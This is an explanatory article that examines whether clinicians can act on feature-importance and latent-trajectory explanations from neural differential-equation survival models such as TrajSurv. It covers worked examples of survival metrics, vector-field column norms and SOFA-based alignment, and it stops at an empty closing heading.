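# Can clinicians act on explanations from neural differential-equation survival models?

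## Survival prediction with neural differential equations

Survival models predict the time until an event such as death, and they learn from every patient in a data set, including those whose event nobody observed. Doctors and statisticians have used them for decades. A newer family uses neural differential equations, in which a neural network trained on patient records sets the rate of change. Many of these models summarise a patient at each moment as a list of numbers, called the latent state, which changes continuously over time. Researchers then use the path of the latent state to explain which measurements change it and which course of illness it resembles.

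Suppose such a model runs beside an intensive-care bed. On the patient's second morning, the screen shows a high risk of death in hospital and gives the reason as a rising level of urea, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. The risk might lead the clinician to keep the patient in the unit or call a senior colleague. A separate, harder question is whether the clinician can also act on the reason, for example by investigating the kidneys before anything else. In *TrajSurv*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) listed blood urea nitrogen among the most important features in their intensive-care mortality model, but warned in an appendix against using such average patterns directly in clinical practice. Still, according to *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026), the risk markers that clinicians can act on often matter as much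 to them as the risk estimate.

### Hazard, censoring and the usual scores

The central quantity in a survival model is the hazard, λ(t): the instantaneous rate of the event at time t among patients who have not yet had it. The survival function S(t), the probability that a patient is still free of the event at time t, follows from it:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

With a constant hazard of 0.02 per day, survival to day 7 is exp(−0.14), or 86.9%. Some models divide time into whole hours or days and multiply the probabilities of surviving each one. A 98% chance of surviving each day gives nearly the same result, 86.8% over seven days.

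Much of the field starts from David Cox's 1972 model. It multiplies a baseline hazard λ₀(t), common to all patients, by a factor exp(g(x)) that depends on the patient's features x, so the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant over time. That is often false. An operation, for example, can raise the risk this week and lower it next year.

Hospital records also end before some patients die. If a patient goes home alive on day 3, the record shows only that they survived at least three days, and statisticians call their survival time censored. Survival models can still learn from these patients. *SODEN* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard training rule, in which a patient who dies at time t contributes λ(t)S(t) to the likelihood and a patient censored at t contributes S(t). The rule assumes that, given the features, the time of censoring carries no further information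 about when the patient would have died. This assumption is doubtful in intensive-care studies. Zeng and colleagues censored survivors at discharge, as did Moon, Groha and Gusev (2022) in *SurvLatent ODE*, and hospitals discharge patients largely because they have got better.

Four invented patients are enough to show how researchers score the predictions.

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk of death by day 7 | The same risk divided by ten |
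|---|---|---|---|
| A | died on day 2 | 60% | 6% |
| B | died on day 5 | 20% | 2% |
| C | went home on day 3 | 30% | 3% |
| D | still alive in hospital on day 10 | 40% | 4% |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs whose risks the model ranks correctly. A pair is comparable when the records show which patient lived longer. Here, four pairs are comparable: A and B, A and C, A and D, and B and D. B and C are not comparable because C left before B died, and neither are C and D. The model ranks three of the four comparable pairs correctly. It gets B and D wrong because it predicted a higher risk for D, who outlived B. The C-index is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

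The C-index depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk, so dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves it unchanged. *The C-index illusion* (2026) makes the general point that a model can rank patients almost perfectly while its probabilities are systematically wrong.

Shrinking the predictions does change the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. Nobody knows whether C was alive on day 7, so the usual correction gives extra weight to the patients who remained under observation after C left, here 1.5 each for B and D. The original predictions score (0.16 + 1.5 × 0.64 + 1.5 × 0.16) / 4 = 0.34, and the shrunken ones score 0.58. Both are worse than the 0.25 that predicting 50% for everyone would have scored.

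A survival model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed event rates, so that about twenty of every hundred patients with a predicted 20% risk of death die. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, so a decent score does not guarantee good calibration. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, calls it essential to assess more than one dimension of performance. However, *Position* (2025) counted the metrics that survival papers report and found the censoring-corrected Brier score in 28.3% of papers and D-calibration, a formal test of calibration, in 9.8%. Most of these papers therefore leave calibration untested, although clinicians depend on it when they act on risks above a threshold, such as 20%.

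### From the neural ODE to the neural CDE

Clinicians order blood tests as needed, so the results are unevenly spaced in time. In the cohort that Zeng and colleagues drew from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, patients had usable measurements in an average of about four of the first 36 hours, and even in those hours more than half of the values were missing. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which update a hidden state step by step, suit evenly spaced data, so researchers commonly divide the timeline into equal bins, average the measurements within each bin and fill the gaps. Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud (2019), in *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series*, object that this destroys information, especially about when the measurements were taken. That timing can matter a good deal because doctors test sicker patients more often.

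A state that exists at every moment needs no bins. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, arrived at one from an unexpected direction. They noticed that some deep networks transform their input by many small additions, h + f(h), layer after layer, and that with ever more layers and ever smaller steps the process becomes a differential equation:

dh/dt = f(h(t), t)

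The function f is the vector field, which gives the speed and direction of the state h at each point. In a neural ODE, f is a neural network. A numerical solver follows the field from a starting state to any later time. The field and the starting state fully determine the path, so the model has no direct way to take in a blood result that arrives after the start.

Rubanova and colleagues offered two remedies. Their ODE-RNN lets the state drift between measurements and corrects it at each one:

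h′ᵢ = ODESolve(f, hᵢ₋₁, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ)

hᵢ = RNNCell(h′ᵢ, xᵢ)

The vector field evolves the state from hᵢ₋₁ to h′ᵢ between measurements, and then the new measurements xᵢ make it jump to hᵢ. This works well for prediction as data come in, but it is awkward for explanation because a single running state mixes the patient's own dynamics with the model's updates from new measurements. Rubanova and colleagues themselves call such models hard to interpret.

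Their latent ODE, a refinement of a design by Chen and colleagues, pulls the two apart. An encoder, itself an ODE-RNN, runs backwards through the whole record and produces a probability distribution for the starting state z₀. The model draws a z₀ from it and solves

dz/dt = f(z(t))

forwards from there. A decoder turns the state at each time back into predicted measurements. Every measurement acts through z₀, and after that only the vector field moves the state. The design has real attractions: the spread of z₀ expresses uncertainty, and a researcher can inspect the vector field separately from the encoder. It also has a consequence that is easy to miss on a plot. Because the encoder has already processed the last measurement when it sets z₀, the path at hour 5 depends on blood drawn at hour 30. Such a path is a reconstruction after the fact, and it may differ from what the same model would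 have drawn at hour 5.

The neural controlled differential equation, or neural CDE, feeds the measurements into the motion itself. Kidger, Morrill and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series*, draw a smooth curve X through the recorded values, with time as an extra channel, and let changes in that curve drive the state:

z(t) = z(t₀) + ∫ f(z(s)) dX(s), with the integral running from t₀ to t

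Here f(z) is a matrix with one column for each measurement and one for time. For a smooth curve, the equation is the same as dz/dt = f(z) · dX/dt. The entries of dX/dt are the feature velocities, the rates at which the clinical measurements change. For example, if the latent state has two numbers, the urea column is currently (0.3, −0.1), and urea rises by 2 units an hour, then urea contributes (0.6, −0.2) per hour to the state's motion. The other features add their own contributions. If urea is very high but steady, its current contribution is zero, although the high level still affects the state through the starting state and its earlier effect on the path. An explanation based on the motion at a given moment therefore describes the effect of changes in the measurements.

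The curve in the original design needs the whole record, because each new value changes the earlier part of the curve. *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Online Prediction Tasks* (2021) points out that a neural CDE of this type cannot predict in real time, which matters at the bedside, and proposes alternatives. TrajSurv uses a type of curve from this later paper.

The other detail is that Kidger and colleagues can add channels that count how often staff have measured each quantity. They tried this on 40,335 intensive-care stays, with only 10.3% of the possible values present, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Adding the counts raised the neural CDE's area under the curve (AUC) from 0.776 to 0.880. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. Much of what the model could learn came from doctors' and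 nurses' decisions to measure, and a feature can look important only because of those decisions.

### Two places for the equation

Some survival models use a differential equation to describe the hazard. In SODEN, Tang and colleagues write one for the cumulative hazard Λ(t), the hazard added up since the start:

dΛ/dt = h(Λ(t), t; x), with Λ(0) = 0

The network h computes the hazard from the accumulated hazard, the time and the patient's features x. The ratio between two patients' hazards can therefore change over time. Tang and colleagues tested SODEN on simulated data with two groups whose survival curves cross, which a Cox model cannot reproduce. SODEN recovered both curves well, though its hazards deviated from the true values at late times, when few patients remained.

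SURVNODE, by Groha, Schmon and Gusev (2020), in *A General Framework for Survival Analysis and Multi-State Modelling*, extends the idea to several conditions, such as healthy, ill and dead. Its unknowns are the probabilities Pᵢⱼ of having passed from condition i to condition j, and they obey the Kolmogorov equations from probability theory:

dPᵢⱼ/dt = Σₖ Pᵢₖ λₖⱼ

A neural network supplies the rates λₖⱼ. The model also has hidden "memory" variables, a form of latent state, that evolve under the same system of equations. In the basic model, the patient's features are fixed. They set the initial values of the memory variables and remain a constant input to the network afterwards. The quantities that change over time in SODEN and SURVNODE describe how risk accumulates, rather than tracking the patient's condition as new blood results arrive.

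Other models use the differential equation to describe how a patient's latent state changes, and derive the hazard from that state. The explanations at issue come from these models, because only they have a latent trajectory, the path of the latent state over time, that a reader can interpret as a course of illness.

SurvLatent ODE is a latent ODE with a survival model on top. Moon and colleagues give the encoder the measurements, with zeros for missing values, markers showing which values are missing, and the time since each feature's last reading. The encoder works backwards from the latest measurement to admission and outputs the mean and spread of z₀. From a sampled z₀, the solver computes one latent trajectory that covers the observed period and continues into the future. A separate decoder for each type of event then converts the state at every hour or day into a hazard. A final layer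 makes the chances of all events, plus the chance of no event, add up to one. This matters for competing risks, as in Moon and colleagues' cancer data, where a patient who dies can no longer develop the blood clot that the model is meant to predict. Survival is the product of the no-event chances since the last measurement. Another decoder reconstructs the measurements, and the model is trained on the reconstruction and the survival likelihood together.

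The model uses one shared trajectory for both clots and death, and the vector field g that governs it takes no measurements as input. Inspecting g cannot show which laboratory value affects the trajectory at hour 20, because none acts on it directly at that hour. Finding out which values matter would require tracing the trajectory back through the encoder.

Bleistein, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Survival Analysis with Controlled Latent States*, model the logarithm of the hazard as a latent state z(t) plus a weighted sum of fixed features such as age. The measurements drive z through a controlled differential equation, which they estimate in two ways. The first is a neural CDE that updates only when a measurement arrives. The second, CoxSig, replaces the neural network with the path's signature, a fixed list of summaries such as how much each feature has changed in total and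 how the changes in two features were ordered in time, continuing to higher orders. The log-hazard is then a weighted sum of those summaries. Its weights can be inspected directly, unlike a neural vector field, but the list grows exponentially with its depth. Bleistein and colleagues tested both versions on simulated processes, aircraft engines and a food supplier's customers, but not on patient records. On the engines and the customers, the neural CDE ranked risk little better than chance, while CoxSig did well.

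TrajSurv also uses a neural CDE, with a larger latent state and an extra training objective that ties the state to a clinical severity score. It follows each patient through the first 36 hours in hospital and passes only the last latent state, z(tₙ), to a Cox-type formula:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) · exp(G(z(tₙ)))

G is another neural network. The latent state at the time of a measurement depends only on measurements up to that time, unlike the path in SurvLatent ODE. Each column of the vector field corresponds to a named clinical feature, so Zeng and colleagues can read feature importance from the columns. However, a column's length describes how strongly the feature affects the latent state. G then computes the risk from that state, so a strong effect on the latent state may or may not change the risk.

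This line of work is still growing. *Multimodal Empirical Bayes Variational Autoencoders for Joint Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Modeling* (2026) uses the same neural ODE trajectory to predict both tumour volume and the hazard of dropout from follow-up. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) adopts the neural CDE viewpoint for general-purpose models of health records and makes the latent trajectory depend on clinical actions.

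### Risk, reason and treatment

A clinician can act on up to three things: the predicted risk, the stated reason for it, and the treatment that reason suggests. The predicted risk can justify closer monitoring, a longer stay in the unit or a conversation with the family. For those decisions, it need not matter why the risk is high, as long as the prediction is accurate for similar patients. The stated reason helps the clinician decide what to check. If urea drives the prediction, the clinician may check urine output and look through the drug chart for anything that harms the kidneys. The suggested treatment might be dialysis to lower the urea.

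Going from the reason for a prediction to a choice of treatment is the largest step. Urea rises when kidneys fail, but also with dehydration or bleeding in the gut, and dialysis treats neither of those. A model that predicts death well from urea may contain no information about the effect of lowering it. In *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, a review of 119 studies, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) separate forecasts of a patient's course under usual care from estimates of the course under a different treatment. They warn that models trained on records of care can confuse the biology of a disease with the behaviour of clinicians. Sometimes the records cannot show what a different treatment would do. In an example from the review, a hospital's protocol sends every patient with creatinine above 3.0 to dialysis, so there are no untreated patients at that level for comparison.

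Researchers who want to answer questions about treatment build and test models specifically for that purpose. *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (2026) takes this causal approach. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* distinguishes how well a model predicts absolute survival from how well it predicts treatment benefit. TrajSurv and SurvLatent ODE forecast outcomes under the care that patients happened to receive, so a treatment inferred from their explanations needs other evidence, such as a trial.

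Acting on the stated reason for a prediction requires less than a treatment claim but more than an accurate forecast. The reason has to describe what the model computes (faithfulness). The data and the model's design should also determine it uniquely (identifiability); otherwise an equally accurate model from another training run could attribute the risk to bilirubin where this one attributes it to urea. The reason has to hold for the individual patient as well as on average. Clinicians who see it should make better decisions than clinicians who see the risk alone. The finished model also needs external validation on patients from places or periods that its developers did not use. Where the law treats such software as a medical device, the explanation must also meet the regulator's requirements.

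## Explanations read from the vector field

TrajSurv provides two explanations. The first shows how changes in the clinical measurements move the latent state, and it comes directly from the equation governing that motion. Its meaning depends on how the model processes a patient's results.

### From blood results to a hazard

The MIMIC-III version of TrajSurv uses 53 clinical features. Zeng and colleagues chose the 50 laboratory results and bedside readings that occur most often in the records, such as urea, lactate, pH and heart rate, and added age, gender and body mass index. The features are on a standardised scale, which normally means that one unit is one standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues kept only the hours in which staff had recorded more than 20 features. Leaving out the sparser hours made training about three times faster and lowered the C-index only from 0.806 to 0.803. It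 also widened the gaps between readings, across which the model has to estimate how fast each feature was changing.

The model draws a curve through each feature's readings. The curve has to be smooth because the calculation uses its slope at every moment, as *Stabilized Neural Prediction of Potential Outcomes in Continuous Time* (2024) explains. TrajSurv uses cubic Hermite splines with backward differences, so the curve between two readings is a cubic polynomial, and its slope at each reading equals the average slope since the previous reading.

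Suppose urea is 20 mg/dL at admission, 26 at hour 6 and still 26 at hour 12. The curve's slope is 1 mg/dL per hour at hour 6 and zero at hour 12. The curve keeps rising for two hours after hour 6, peaks at about 26.9 and falls back to 26 by hour 12. The model uses this rise and fall, although the laboratory found no change. The curve after hour 6 also depends on the hour-12 result, so nobody at hour 8 could have computed its slope.

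The feature velocities behind the explanation depend partly on the modeller's choice of curve. Zeng and colleagues also tried a curve that holds each value constant until the next result and then steps to the new value, so urea in the example would not change between hours 6 and 12. The C-index with this curve was 0.789, not far below the 0.803 with the smooth one, so accuracy alone gives only a modest reason to prefer one curve to another.

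The first set of readings, X(0), goes into a small neural network g, which produces the starting state z(0) = g(X(0)). This is a list of 32 or 64 numbers; Zeng and colleagues tried both sizes. From there, the neural CDE moves the state:

dz/dt = f(z) · dX/dt

The motion stops at the last reading, at most 36 hours after admission. The network G then turns the final state into the log-risk score for the Cox-type formula. The model measures time to death from the last reading.

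Training adjusts all three networks together. For each death, the main objective compares the patient's score with those of everyone still at risk, and a second term penalises pairs of patients ranked in the wrong order. A third term ties the latent state to the SOFA score, which sums six organ scores to rate intensive-care severity from 0 to 24. On held-out MIMIC-III patients, TrajSurv had the highest C-index of the eight models compared.

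### Columns, lengths and angles

For a patient in a given latent state, f(z) is a table of numbers, with a row for each number in the latent state and columns for the features and time. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* describes it as a linear map that depends on the state. Because the map is linear, the features' contributions to the state's motion at any moment add up, and a reader can separate them exactly. Most neural networks do not allow this.

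The urea column gives the change in the latent state per unit rise in urea. Zeng and colleagues define a feature's importance as the length, or norm, of its column, and the relevance of two features to each other as the cosine of the angle between their columns. A cosine of 1 means that rises in both features push the state in the same direction, 0 means that the pushes are at right angles, and −1 means that they are in opposite directions.

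Here is the arithmetic for an invented patient with a two-number latent state and three features. The units are standard deviations, and the time column is zero for simplicity.

| Feature | Column of f(z) | Column norm | Velocity per hour | Contribution to motion per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urea | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.05 | (0.04, 0.03) |
| Creatinine | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.20 | (0, 0.10) |
| Bicarbonate | (−0.3, 0) | 0.3 | −0.10 | (0.03, 0) |

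The state moves by the sum of the contributions, (0.07, 0.13) per hour. The cosine between urea and creatinine is (0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.6. The cosine between urea and bicarbonate is (0.8 × −0.3) / (1.0 × 0.3) = −0.8, so a fall in bicarbonate pushes the state in roughly the same direction as a rise in urea.

The column norm measures how sensitive the latent state is to a feature, not how much the feature has changed. Urea has the largest norm here, but creatinine is moving this patient's state twice as far per hour because it is changing four times as fast. The norm also leaves out G, so it does not measure a feature's effect on the predicted risk.

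Age, gender and body mass index stay constant over 36 hours, so their velocity is zero and they can affect the prediction only through the starting state. Their columns are multiplied by zero in every patient, so the training data don't constrain the norms of those columns. A ranking of all 53 features by column norm should therefore leave these three out.

The matrix depends on the state, so its columns differ between patients and from hour to hour. Zeng and colleagues sampled latent states across patients and times, averaged the matrices, and read lengths and angles from the average. Averaging first can distort both measurements. Suppose a second patient has the same creatinine column as the first, (0, 0.5), but a urea column of (−0.8, 0.6). Urea has a norm of 1.0 in both patients, and its cosine with creatinine is 0.6 in both. But the average urea column is (0, 0.6), which has a norm of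 0.6 and a cosine with creatinine of 1. Averaging the matrices shrinks the apparent importance of any feature whose effect changes direction between patients, and it can make two features look more alike than they are in any patient. Averaging the norms instead would have avoided the first problem.

### The findings in MIMIC-III

In the MIMIC-III test set, the features with the longest average columns included blood urea nitrogen, total bilirubin, white blood cell count, creatinine and haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells). Zeng and colleagues compared the ranking with earlier work on predicting death in intensive care, particularly a 2021 model by Chia and colleagues. That model's six most important features included urea, creatinine, haematocrit, lactate and pH. The first three are also among the five that the TrajSurv paper highlights.

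This agreement is only mildly reassuring. Chia and colleagues ranked features by their value for predicting death, while the column norm ranks them by how much they move a latent state, so a match between the lists does not validate either. TrajSurv's training also explicitly aligns the latent state with the SOFA score, which uses bilirubin to grade the liver and creatinine to grade the kidneys. The state would therefore probably respond to bilirubin and creatinine even if they added little to the prediction of death.

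The cosines are more distinctive. The directions in which urea and creatinine shift the state had a cosine of 0.60 ± 0.06 across three random seeds, and urea, bilirubin and white cell count stayed in the top five. Zeng and colleagues describe the two kidney markers as shifting the state in "nearly identical directions". That is too strong, since a cosine of 0.60 is an angle of about 53 degrees. But it is far above chance, since two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.18 of zero in 32 dimensions and within about 0.13 in 64. So rises in urea and creatinine have related but distinct effects in the model. This makes clinical sense because both rise when the kidneys fail, but urea also rises for other reasons.

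The cosine for urea and bicarbonate was strongly negative. Zeng and colleagues cite clinical studies in which the two were inversely related, including one where bicarbonate supplements were associated with lower urea in patients with chronic kidney failure. These studies support the result only weakly, because a cosine describes how the latent state responds to each feature, and two features could rise and fall together in every patient while pushing the state in opposite directions. A better argument is that failing kidneys tend to raise urea and lower bicarbonate, because the body retains acid. A model that has learned this pattern should respond to both changes as signs of the same deterioration, which would produce a negative cosine.

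### The case for explaining changes

Zeng and colleagues justify reading explanations from the vector field by arguing that established feature-ranking methods mostly explain the contribution of a feature's value, whereas clinicians also reason from its rate of change. Their example is creatinine, whose change over time defines acute kidney injury. A common criterion is a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. A patient whose creatinine has been 2.0 mg/dL for years and one whose creatinine has risen from 0.8 to 2.0 since yesterday have the same reading today, but a doctor would treat them very differently. An explanation based only on the current value would not distinguish them.

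The split into contributions is exact at each moment and uses a matrix that the model computes anyway, so there is no need to test the model on thousands of altered patients, some of them medically impossible. The contributions also change continuously, because both the latent state and the slope of the curve do. Some rival methods lack this property. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), GradientSHAP explanations for two patients with circulatory failure changed markedly between adjacent five-minute steps, although the patients' condition can hardly have changed that much in that time.

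Much of what matters about a patient is already in the first set of readings, but the vector field accounts only for later changes. If a patient arrives with a urea of 90 mg/dL and it stays at 90, urea affects the prediction only through g, the network that sets the starting state, and column norms don't measure g's effect. With about four usable hours per patient, there are typically only three intervals in which anything can change, so the starting state may well account for a large part of the prediction.

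The evidence on trends is mixed. Zeng and colleagues found that their model's latent states followed the level of severity more closely than its trend. They relate this to a 2001 study by Ferreira and colleagues, in which average and peak SOFA scores predicted death better than changes in the score. Trends may still matter, but an explanation confined to changes can leave out the main reason a patient is at risk.

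### SHAP, permutation importance and attention

Zeng and colleagues present the vector field as a complement to the usual methods, which is fair because they answer different questions.

SHAP is the most widely used explanation method. It divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%. Given only a patient's urea, the model predicts 16%; given only the lactate, 14%; and given both, 30%. Adding urea first raises the risk by 6 points, and adding it second raises it by 16, so urea gets the average, 11 points. Lactate gets 9 by the same calculation. Together they account for the 20-point difference between this patient's risk and the average.

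With more features, the method averages over every possible order, which takes far too long to do exactly, so programs average over a sample of orders instead. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) describes two related methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one patient, and integrated gradients add up the model's sensitivity along a straight line from a reference patient to the real one.

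Permutation importance is a cruder method, in which a researcher shuffles one feature's values among patients and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. Attention weights exist only in networks with an attention mechanism, which weights the inputs or time steps before combining them. Researchers often interpret these weights as the importance of each input or time step.

| Method | What it measures | Usual scope |
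|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How far a feature's value moves the prediction away from the average | One patient |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy the model loses without the feature's information | A whole test set |
| Attention | How much weight the network gives an input or time step | One patient |
| Column norm | How far the latent state moves per unit change in a feature | In TrajSurv, an average over patients and times |

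A clinician at the bedside wants to know why a particular patient's risk is high, and of the four, SHAP comes closest to answering that. The average column norm is more useful to someone checking the model, such as a developer testing whether it reacts strongly to a feature that should not matter. The main addition to SHAP is the cosine, which shows whether the model responds to two changes in the same way. SHAP can compute interactions, but these measure whether two features have a joint effect beyond their separate ones.

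Zeng and colleagues call SHAP typically static because, although researchers can run it at different times, it does not by itself model how a patient evolves. That is a fair description of basic SHAP, but it omits versions made for data recorded over time. Nguyen and Guilloux note in *DynSurvX* (2026) that TimeSHAP (2021) and WindowSHAP (2023) already explained which features influence a prediction and when they do so.

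### From the average to one patient

Besides warning against direct clinical use, Zeng and colleagues note that average patterns may not hold in individual cases and ask readers to interpret the importance and relevance scores with caution. They leave patient-level analysis of the vector field to future studies, and their two patient case studies use the path of the latent state instead.

The caution is justified because a plot of the average does not show how patients differ. *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* used a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital and plotted how each patient's prediction changed as one feature varied. The relationships differed widely between patients.

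TrajSurv's design would allow patient-level explanations. All patients share the same function f, but each has their own state and readings, as in the model by Bleistein and colleagues. A program could evaluate f at the patient's current state, multiply each column by that feature's velocity, and list the contributions, as in the table for the invented patient. These contributions would still describe motion in the latent space, and would have to pass through G as well to describe risk.

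Two years before TrajSurv, Chen, Bijlani and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Differentiable Latent States for Healthcare Time-series Data*, interpreted the same neural CDE matrix as the latent state's sensitivity to each feature. They compared pairs of very different patients and counted which features most often explained the shift in each latent number. They then used SHAP to link the latent numbers to the prediction, a link that column norms don't provide. However, their heat maps again pool many comparisons.

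Chen, Bijlani and colleagues tested the approach on 12,000 intensive-care patients, using a model that predicts sepsis from 72 hourly steps. The most influential latent number was one at the 36th hour. Its top features were the running totals of systolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation and breathing rate, and low totals went with a higher predicted risk of sepsis. This pattern may largely reflect record-keeping rather than physiology, because the original features were rescaled to lie between 1 and 2 and missing hours were filled with zeros. If the totals use the rescaled values, every recorded hour adds at least 1 and every missing hour adds nothing, so a short record lowers all three totals. The explanation might then correctly identify what the model responds to but still mislead a clinician who took it as a statement about blood pressure.

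Another approach changes a feature's whole course rather than its value at one instant. *Neural ODE enhanced linear mixed effect models for estimating complex association patterns* (2026) replaced every subject's body mass index or glucose with set profiles, such as a gradual rise or a late spike, and solved the equation again for each. Profiles that had the same endpoints but changed differently in between produced different latent states, so the model had retained information about the feature's history. A column of f(z) cannot show this because it describes only the response to a small change at one moment. This analysis, too, averaged the resulting paths over the population.

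Zeng and colleagues proposed analyzing the vector field for individual patients, but no such analysis seems to have followed. Zeng's 2026 dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Modeling of Patient Trajectory with Longitudinal Electronic Health Records*, includes the continuous-time model as one of four aims and then turns to language-model agents that look for early signs of cancer. None of the four aims is to analyze the vector field for individual patients.

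Patient-level explanation has advanced mainly through SHAP. Nguyen and Guilloux's method first treats each feature's whole history as one player to find which features matter for a patient's predicted survival. It then divides those features' histories into ever finer time windows to find when each one mattered. The method needs only the model's predictions, so in principle it would work on TrajSurv.

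CoxSig, one of the three models Nguyen and Guilloux tested, also has a latent state driven by changes in the measurements. In simulated data, where only two of five changing features affected the risk, CoxSig predicted best and its explanations came closest to the theoretical pattern. On records of 312 patients with a liver disease, it did worse than the other two models, and its explanations gave heavy weight to age. On breast cancer records, the three models predicted about equally well but gave substantially different explanations. Nguyen and Guilloux advise caution in interpreting them.

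*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) treats every feature in every time bin as a separate player. It also shows how much the explanation depends on the values used to replace hidden ones. The common marginal approach takes replacements from other patients regardless of the rest of the record, which can produce a creatinine level that jumps from normal to very high and back within hours. The conditional approach uses values that are plausible given the rest of the record. For Dynamic-DeepHit, a recurrent network trained on data from the same liver disease, the marginal approach assigned all the importance to the last visit, while the conditional approach assigned more of it to earlier visits. With the same model, a clinician could therefore get two accounts of when the trouble started.

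## Explanations read from latent trajectories

TrajSurv's second explanation compares a patient's latent trajectory with those of other patients. If the trajectory runs close to those of people who deteriorated and died, the explanation for a high predicted risk is that this patient's illness is taking a similar course. Doctors often reason this way from patients they remember. The comparison helps only if closeness in the latent space means similarity in illness, and ordinary training does not ensure that.

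### Clinical alignment

Zeng and colleagues call this property clinical alignment and define it in two ways. Latent states at a single moment are aligned if nearby states belong to patients whose condition and trend are similar. Trajectories over a whole stay are aligned if similar paths represent similar courses of illness. The second definition is necessary because states from different hours are hard to compare. A patient's latent state at hour 30 may be far from their latent state at hour 5 because their condition has changed, or only because every patient's latent state drifts with time.

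Zeng and colleagues measure a patient's condition using the total SOFA score and its six organ scores, which they recalculate every hour. The trend at a given hour is the average rate of change over the four hours around it.

Alignment is different from predictive accuracy. A model that used only SOFA scores would be perfectly aligned with SOFA, but the SOFA-only model in the TrajSurv paper had a lower C-index on MIMIC-III than TrajSurv (0.754 vs. 0.803). Conversely, a model could rank risks very well while placing a patient with liver failure beside one with lung failure because both have a 30% risk of death.

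Alignment with SOFA also does not guarantee biological truth, because SOFA is a scoring convention that partly records treatment. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sepsis subphenotyping based on organ dysfunction trajectory* that the cardiovascular score depends on the dose of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. A fall in that score can therefore mean that the circulation has recovered or that a doctor is trying a lower dose.

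### Training the latent space on SOFA

The survival part of TrajSurv's training acts through the last latent state, so it gives little direct guidance on where the earlier states should lie. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss, a penalty based on comparisons between states. It takes pairs of latent states, i and j, from the patients in a training batch:

L = −(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ · log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/κ₁) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/κ₁) ]

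Here N is the number of states in the batch, sim is the similarity of two latent states, and κ₁ (set to 2) controls how sharply the loss responds to it. The sum over k includes only the states that are clinically further from i than j is. Clinical distance combines the SOFA score s and its trend v:

|sᵢ − sⱼ| + δ|vᵢ − vⱼ|, with δ = 20

The remaining factor, Φᵢⱼ = exp(−|tᵢ − tⱼ|/κ₂), gives less weight to pairs that are far apart in time.

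Suppose patients i, j and k have steady SOFA scores of 8, 9 and 3, and similarity is minus the distance between latent states. If j is at distance 1 from i and k is at distance 4, the pair i and j adds −1.5 to the sum before the time weight is applied. If the distances are swapped, the pair adds +1.5. Training lowers the loss, so it moves j towards i and k away from i.

Zeng and colleagues selected a κ₂ of 30 hours, so a pair of states six hours apart keeps 82% of its weight and a pair 36 hours apart keeps 30%. The weight therefore falls fairly slowly as the time gap grows. By comparison, the trend seems heavily weighted. If it is measured in points per hour, as its formula implies, a one-point rise over four hours counts as much as a five-point difference in the score itself.

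Zeng and colleagues tested alignment by correlating the distance between pairs of patients' latent states at each hour with the difference in their SOFA scores. Without the contrastive loss, the correlation was relatively high at the end of the 36 hours but dropped considerably in the middle. Adding the loss made it significantly higher in the middle and kept it high at the end. The correlation with the SOFA trend rose only slightly, despite the heavy weight on the trend. The loss also slightly improved the model's ranking of patients.

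The result without the contrastive loss is more informative, because that model learned from survival alone and its final states were still arranged roughly by SOFA score. This suggests that SOFA captures something that matters for predicting death, although the model's inputs include creatinine, bilirubin and platelets, which SOFA also uses.

The improvement in the middle of the stay is weaker evidence because Zeng and colleagues trained the latent space on SOFA and then checked it against SOFA. On new patients, such a check can show that the model has learned the intended arrangement, but not that the arrangement captures anything about illness that SOFA misses. To show that, they would have to compare the latent space with something left out of training, such as a different severity score or a later need for dialysis. They also measured the correlation one hour at a time, so it tests the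 alignment of individual states, not whole trajectories.

Zeng and colleagues argue that using severity scores is justified because they represent established clinical knowledge. This is reasonable, since clinicians already know what a SOFA score of 10 means, and a latent space without such an anchor could be arranged in ways that nobody can interpret. They also accept that SOFA does not fully describe a patient and that many areas of medicine have no comparable score. They suggest that later models could instead use key clinical variables or knowledge graphs (structured maps of medical facts).

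However, anchoring the explanation to SOFA limits what it can add, because a clinician can already look up a patient's SOFA score. TrajSurv predicts death better than SOFA does, presumably because it uses other information or combines the same information more flexibly. An explanation in terms of SOFA cannot show why TrajSurv predicts better.

### Four courses of illness

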